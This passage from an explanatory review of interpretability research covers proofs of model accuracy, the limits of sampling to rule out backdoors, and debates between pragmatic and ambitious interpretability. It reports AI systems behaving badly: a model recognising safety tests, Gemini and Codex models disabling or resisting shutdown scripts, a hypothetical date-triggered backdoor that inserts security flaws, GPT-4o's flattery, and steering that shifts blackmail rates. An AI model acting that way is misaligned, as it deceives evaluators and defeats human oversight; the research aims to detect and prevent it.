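The strictest standard is a formal proof that covers every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. The task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which gives 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

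The networks had a single attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends more to larger numbers, with each step up multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies what it attends to. The team trained 151 such networks, which had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

Running a network on every input proves its accuracy but takes a lot of computation. An explanation of how the network works allows a shorter proof of the same accuracy. For example, because the attention head averages what it reads, a network that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on related inputs with four. The proof then has to check far fewer cases.

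| Proof | Operations (rounded) | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group numbers well below the largest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker, even though the networks are no less accurate than before. The guarantee is weaker because the proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would hurt accuracy most, rather than zeros or averages. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

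Better understanding can recover some of the loss. A quick way to bound the worst case of a sum is to add the worst cases of its terms, even if they can't occur together. The team knew which terms barely varied with certain inputs, and used this to rule out many of the impossible combinations. Without that step, the guarantee in the last row would fall to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation. The guarantees also tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the simple account of attention more closely. The strength of a proof of a given length therefore measures how good an explanation is, without requiring a choice between zeros, averages and resampling.

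Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to proofs about longer computations. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the product had only a small error. But when the team approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

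Worst-case error bounds get looser as models get deeper. If each layer could make an earlier error up to 1.5 times as large, the bound would be about five times the original error after four layers and about 37 billion times after 60. In a real model the errors might mostly cancel, but a proof can use that only if someone can show why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst cases, which would give up the guarantee. They left larger models with MLP layers and more complex tasks to later work.

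A proof also needs an exact definition of success, which is available for "outputs the largest number" but not for "never deceives the user". Even a guarantee of 99.92% accuracy on the largest-number task would allow about 13,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs.

### Claims that something is absent

Those 13,000 inputs matter because safety often depends on showing that something is absent, such as a backdoor or a hidden objective, and testing a sample of inputs can establish little about that. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

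Suppose researchers inspect 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons at random, as Cammarata did, and none has some worrying property. If a share p of all the neurons had it, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%.

At 95% confidence, up to about 1,800 neurons could still have the property. Cammarata was estimating how common interpretable neurons are, and a sample of 500 is enough for that. The number of neurons to inspect rises steeply as the property becomes rarer.

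| Neurons with the property | Neurons to inspect for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,800 | 500 |
| 100 | 9,100 |
| 10 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 292,000 |

If a harmful mechanism in GPT-2 XL had about 100 neurons, as the circuit for verb agreement does, a random sample of 500 neurons would include none of them about 85% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that researchers would recognise the property. If they recognised it only half the time, the 1,800 would become about 3,700. Mueller and colleagues' search for a carry variable shows how hard recognition can be. They write that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a nonlinear form that the methods can't detect. A failed search doesn't show which is the case.

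Inspecting every neuron would still not be enough, because harmless parts can combine into a harmful computation, as in the example of the neurons for socks and pointed objects. A later layer could combine a neuron for dates after 2027 with one for a particular company to determine when the model inserts a security flaw into code. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a sample of 500 neurons contains fewer than 125,000 of those pairs.

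A similar problem arises when researchers ablate parts one by one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different methods find the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the main heads are missing. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the value used to replace the head's output, where 0.5 is chance. Measuring a head's effect after removing others raised the scores to between 0.94 and 0.97. But the researchers already knew which heads had backups. If the mechanism were unknown, they would also have to guess which parts to remove together.

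### Ruling out a specific hypothesis

Partial evidence still has some value. The claim "this model has no hidden objective" is too broad to test, but a narrower hypothesis may make a prediction that an experiment can contradict.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the repeated name or its position. When they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, which take input from these heads. When they changed the position instead, the figure was at least 88%. The team could therefore rule out that the heads mainly passed on the name in these sentences, even though they did not fully know how the heads worked.

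This worked because the swap replaced the heads' whole output, so it would have changed the name if the name had been there in any form, linear or not. A search for a "name" feature could have failed just because the name was represented in a way the search didn't cover. The second experiment also mattered because it showed that the method could detect an effect when there was one.

The same approach could test the invented example of the security flaw. If the model inserts flaws only when it has read a date after 2027, replacing everything that later layers can read from the date should stop it. If the flaws remain, the date does not trigger them in those prompts. Researchers would have to suspect the date, but they would not need to find the two neurons or know how they interact.

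A negative result can still lower the probability of a less precise hypothesis. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a certain kind of flaw, and an audit finds that kind of flaw 60% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. Researchers can estimate the 60% detection rate by auditing models with planted flaws, but the estimate applies only to flaws they knew how to plant.

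## Which goals researchers defend, and on what grounds

Nobody has a test that could show an explanation of a large model is complete, and researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a complete explanation. Some want to explain everything a network computes, even if it takes a decade. Others have given up on complete reverse engineering and work instead on problems where they can measure success within weeks. A few think the field gets more money and attention than its results justify.

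### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to pursue near-complete reverse engineering. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why it stopped. The team now starts with a goal for future AI systems, such as ensuring that safety tests still work on models that can recognise a test. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that should track progress towards that goal.

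Nanda's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for the concept of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda said that the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem, and that a vector from a single pair of prompts had worked.

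The 8% does not quite prove that the model had been hiding its behaviour, because the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour. In that case, the steering could have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. Nanda's team thinks this is unlikely but says researchers should check for it.

His other example is his team's research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the first half of 2024 the team worked on better reconstructions, and Nanda says he learned little because nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful intent, where plain probes outperformed the SAEs.

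The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. When the researchers read its written reasoning, they found that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown came first. They told it that the shutdown took priority, and it then always complied. Nobody had to examine an activation. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after this instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.)

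The team makes these choices because it thinks a model has some clear structure that accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has made progress on the clear structure but very little on the rules of thumb.

Critics object that measurable tasks reward short-term results. Newton and Darwin could not have named a proxy task for their theories in advance, and a rule to look for signs of success within two weeks would have discouraged both. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and wants part of the field to continue it, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work. It treats the two-week mark as a point to decide whether to continue, not as a deadline.

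Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss every lie a model tells without writing something like that first.

I find it telling where Nanda's best example came from.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, usually explores a question freely and uses a measurable task mainly as a final check. The Sonnet 4.5 work therefore supports using practical problems to test results more than using them to choose projects.

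### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends full mechanistic understanding, the goal that Nanda's team gave up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares it to having a debugger, which pauses a program and shows its variables. A programmer using one can often discover several false assumptions at once, instead of printing one value at a time and guessing what is wrong. Gao thinks full understanding would help most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for instance that a model is honest and that it is only pretending to be.

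Comparing a neural network to a computer program shows why a complete account of the network would be valuable, but not whether anyone can produce one. A debugger works because people wrote the program and named its variables, whereas researchers studying a neural network first have to find the variables.

Gao also argues that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on a new kind of model. Similarly, someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works doesn't know when the fault will return. Researchers who know why a method works have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

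Gao also disputes that full understanding is too vague to measure. Researchers can measure it by running a model on activations predicted from written explanations, or by applying causal scrubbing to a circuit. Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and raise the standard over time. He suggests that a realistic milestone would be an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

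One commenter on Gao's post replied that full human understanding is unattainable, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all in mind. Limiting the goal to particular questions leaves the same problem, because to be certain of an answer, a researcher must know that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides it, which requires an account of the whole model. Backup heads show that this difficulty arises in practice. The commenter asked how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one if researchers settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter still likes most of the ambitious projects and thinks many of them are more likely to carry over to very different AI systems.

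Another commenter thought pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less. Training or selecting models against a signal of bad behaviour also favours models that hide it. Explaining what causes the behaviour might let developers fix the cause. This commenter called a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

Much of the disagreement over goals is about how soon dangerous systems will arrive. A researcher who expects them within three years and one who expects them in fifteen could agree on all the evidence and still choose different projects.

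### Training models with few connections

Gao's optimism rests largely on experiments that he and his colleagues at OpenAI report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron is connected to every number in the residual stream. The team trained transformers in which most of these connections are zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few of these numbers.

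The method adds one operation to each training step:

W ← keep the k largest entries of (W + ordinary update), and set the rest to zero.

"Largest" here means largest in absolute value. Training starts with all the weights available and gradually lowers k. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The team also kept about a quarter of the activations at each point and set the rest to zero.

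The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. The algorithm held everything outside the circuit at its average value over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

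One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron is active on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

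Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so the average falls as the list gets longer. If each opening bracket counts as 1, a list inside a list, which has two, averages 0.2 after ten tokens, compared with 0.1 for a simple list. After 40 tokens the nested list's average is only 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a simple one. The team found this error in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is better evidence for an explanation than matching the answers the researchers started with.

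Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a "terrible cost" and accepts the drawback of having to train new models in order to get clean circuits. The team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters. The OpenAI researchers say their method will not make it feasible to fully interpret leading models.

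The researchers suggest two ways around this. One is to build a series of sparse models, up to the level of GPT-3's ability, and look for patterns that recur in dense models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect.

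A sparse model might cover only a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusal. That would bring the method much closer to explaining competing objectives, but the tasks studied so far are much simpler. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

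*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the small circuits don't reflect what the full models compute. The search could find a circuit with a low loss even for a nonsense task, and attention patterns that mattered in the full model could be missing from the circuit. This is probably because the algorithm looks for any small set of parts that can do the task, so it may assemble a solution the full model doesn't use. The OpenAI team had shown that removing a circuit badly damaged performance, but parts can be necessary and still work differently in the full model.

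*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. This suggests that sparse training makes networks easier to interpret, even if the method for extracting circuits needs improvement.

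### Building concepts into the model

The company Guide Labs changes the architecture less drastically. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that learns by restoring masked words in a text. Between its last transformer layer and its output matrix is a concept module, which expresses the final vector as a sum:

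final vector = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The output matrix is linear, so each logit is also a sum of contributions from these parts. The sum is exact, unlike an SAE's reconstruction. In an invented example, the logit for "court" is 4.0, with 2.5 from a "law" concept, 0.8 from unnamed concepts and 0.7 from the remainder. Removing the "law" concept would lower the logit to 1.5.

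Training a model this way requires text labelled with concepts. Guide Labs built a system that generated hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these to label over a trillion tokens.

The company then trained models over a thousandfold range of compute, with and without the module. The module made them somewhat less efficient, but the penalty did not grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The module accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Guide Labs expects that share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

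These drawbacks are tiny compared with those of weight-sparse training, but the module also explains much less. The exact sum covers only the step from concepts to words, not how an ordinary-looking stack of transformer layers determines which concepts are active. An undisclosed objective might also have no label among the 33,000 and could then affect the output through the unnamed concepts or the remainder. The results come from the company that built the model, and the model is about 350 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

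### Anthropic's scan and Goodfire's neurons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that understanding how models work seems of overriding importance. One of his less familiar reasons was that their opacity makes it harder to judge whether AI systems are, or might become, sentient and deserving of rights. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

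A medical scan can reveal a problem without explaining every cell, so the aim of building a similar tool for models is closer to finding undisclosed objectives than to complete reverse engineering. Anthropic's attribution graphs fit this aim reasonably well. Gao counts them as ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour to work on leading models.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that the loss of rigour can matter. In a toy model whose true computation the researchers knew, the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. For a large model, a graph with such shortcuts might correctly predict an answer but omit the intermediate decision an auditor wanted to find.

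Cammarata is more optimistic about whole networks. He says his retrained version of InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and that he found similarly clear neurons in Kimi K3.

His comparison with a crossword also challenges the usual approach of explaining one behaviour first and hoping to cover the rest later. If each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, a whole network might be easier to explain than one part alone. But these limits help only if researchers can tell when an explanation is wrong. A loose description such as "pointed shapes" would fit many neighbours, and thousands of such descriptions could be consistent with one another without explaining the network.

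### The compression objection

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the ambitious goal. They note that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times smaller. They argue that if so short a description captured the model, developers could probably replace the model with something much simpler.

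The modular-addition network fits this argument because one line of mathematics describes how it adds, and one line of code could replace it. A language model, however, has learned a vast number of unrelated facts and exceptions, so nobody should expect a single formula to describe them.

The objection is weaker against less complete explanations. A description of how a model retrieves capital cities doesn't have to list them all. Hendrycks and Hiscott's best point is their reply that compression loses the edge cases, where many safety risks arise. An accurate explanation of how a model usually refuses harmful requests could still leave out the rare wording that gets past the refusal.

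Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field has a poor record. Their examples include image-based explanations that barely changed when researchers randomised parts of the network, and the partial results of the months-long Chinchilla study. They recommend studying a model from the top down, as meteorologists study weather systems without following every molecule. Researchers would find patterns across many neurons that represent something like honesty, then monitor or change them. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore oppose tracing everything a model does, but share much of the pragmatic programme.

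Christopher Potts of Stanford responds to several such criticisms in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems, and he points out that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. But biologists have no complete explanation of any animal, so the comparison supports partial understanding as a goal better than it supports complete understanding.

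Potts concedes that interpretability had not yet produced a clear success for safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts wrote this in August 2025, before the work on Sonnet 4.5, which better shows what examining a model's internals can add. That success came from a simple steering vector, though, as Hendrycks and Hiscott might have predicted.

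The most direct answer to the compression objection is that no single person needs to understand the whole explanation. AI agents could write and test millions of descriptions, and people could look up the ones they need, as they would in an encyclopedia. The weight-sparse paper anticipates that explaining complex behaviour will require such automation, because the circuits would become enormous.

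This removes the limit on length but makes the results harder to trust. Barez and colleagues warn that one automated system can repeat the same mistake across every feature it describes, whereas human investigators are at least somewhat independent. A language model may also report mainly positive results, or results that researchers seem to want. Barez and colleagues propose that people check a random sample, for example 5% of the explanations. For a million explanations, that is 50,000 checks, or about two years' work for one person at five minutes each. Such a sample would reveal a common error but could easily miss a false description of one important mechanism.

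### Beyond the two camps

Barez and colleagues distinguish six approaches to interpretability, including pragmatic, ambitious and automated interpretability. The other three are developmental interpretability, which studies how mechanisms form during training; interpretability across time, which tries to predict and prevent unwanted behaviour while a model is still learning; and introspective interpretability, which trains models to report on their own internal states.

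Some of these approaches could avoid the need to explain a finished model in full. In one study the survey describes, researchers removed text relevant to biological threats before training a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model remained resistant to later training on 300 million tokens of such text. Introspective reports are easy to collect, but they may be plausible fabrications or may conceal an objective. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend checking the reports with interventions and never relying on the reports to show that a model has no hidden objective.

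They rate the pragmatic approach as highly scalable and moderately robust to deception, and the ambitious approach as hard to scale but highly robust. These ratings are expert judgements about what each approach could achieve, not measurements. Nobody has a complete explanation of a large model, so the ambitious approach's robustness is untested.

The table compares the five goals from the start of the report by what researchers have demonstrated so far. Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so the third column gives the largest known size or names the commercial models involved.

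| Goal | What would count as success | Largest model | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reverse engineering | An account that can replace every part of the network without changing what it does | Modular-addition network, 226,000 parameters, nearly complete | Formulas replaced 433 of 512 neurons and the loss rose by only 3% | No language model comes close, and several explanations may fit the same network |
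| Explaining one behaviour | A circuit that correctly predicts the effects of new prompts and interventions | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters, in part; Claude 3.5 Haiku | The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small predicted a new kind of error | Results depend on the prompts and the type of ablation, and backup parts can be missed |
| Finding an undisclosed objective | Auditors identify an objective that nobody has described to them | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters; Claude 3.5 Haiku | AI agents found a planted objective from descriptions of activations, without the training data | Objectives that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones |
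| Detecting a state | Few misses and few false alarms on unfamiliar inputs | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probes matched a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost | Attackers adapt, and most alarms can be false when the state is rare |
| Changing a behaviour | The intended change, with no harm to other abilities or safeguards | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion parameters; Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Steering towards "desperate" and "calm" moved the rate of blackmail in opposite directions | Side effects may appear only on borderline requests |
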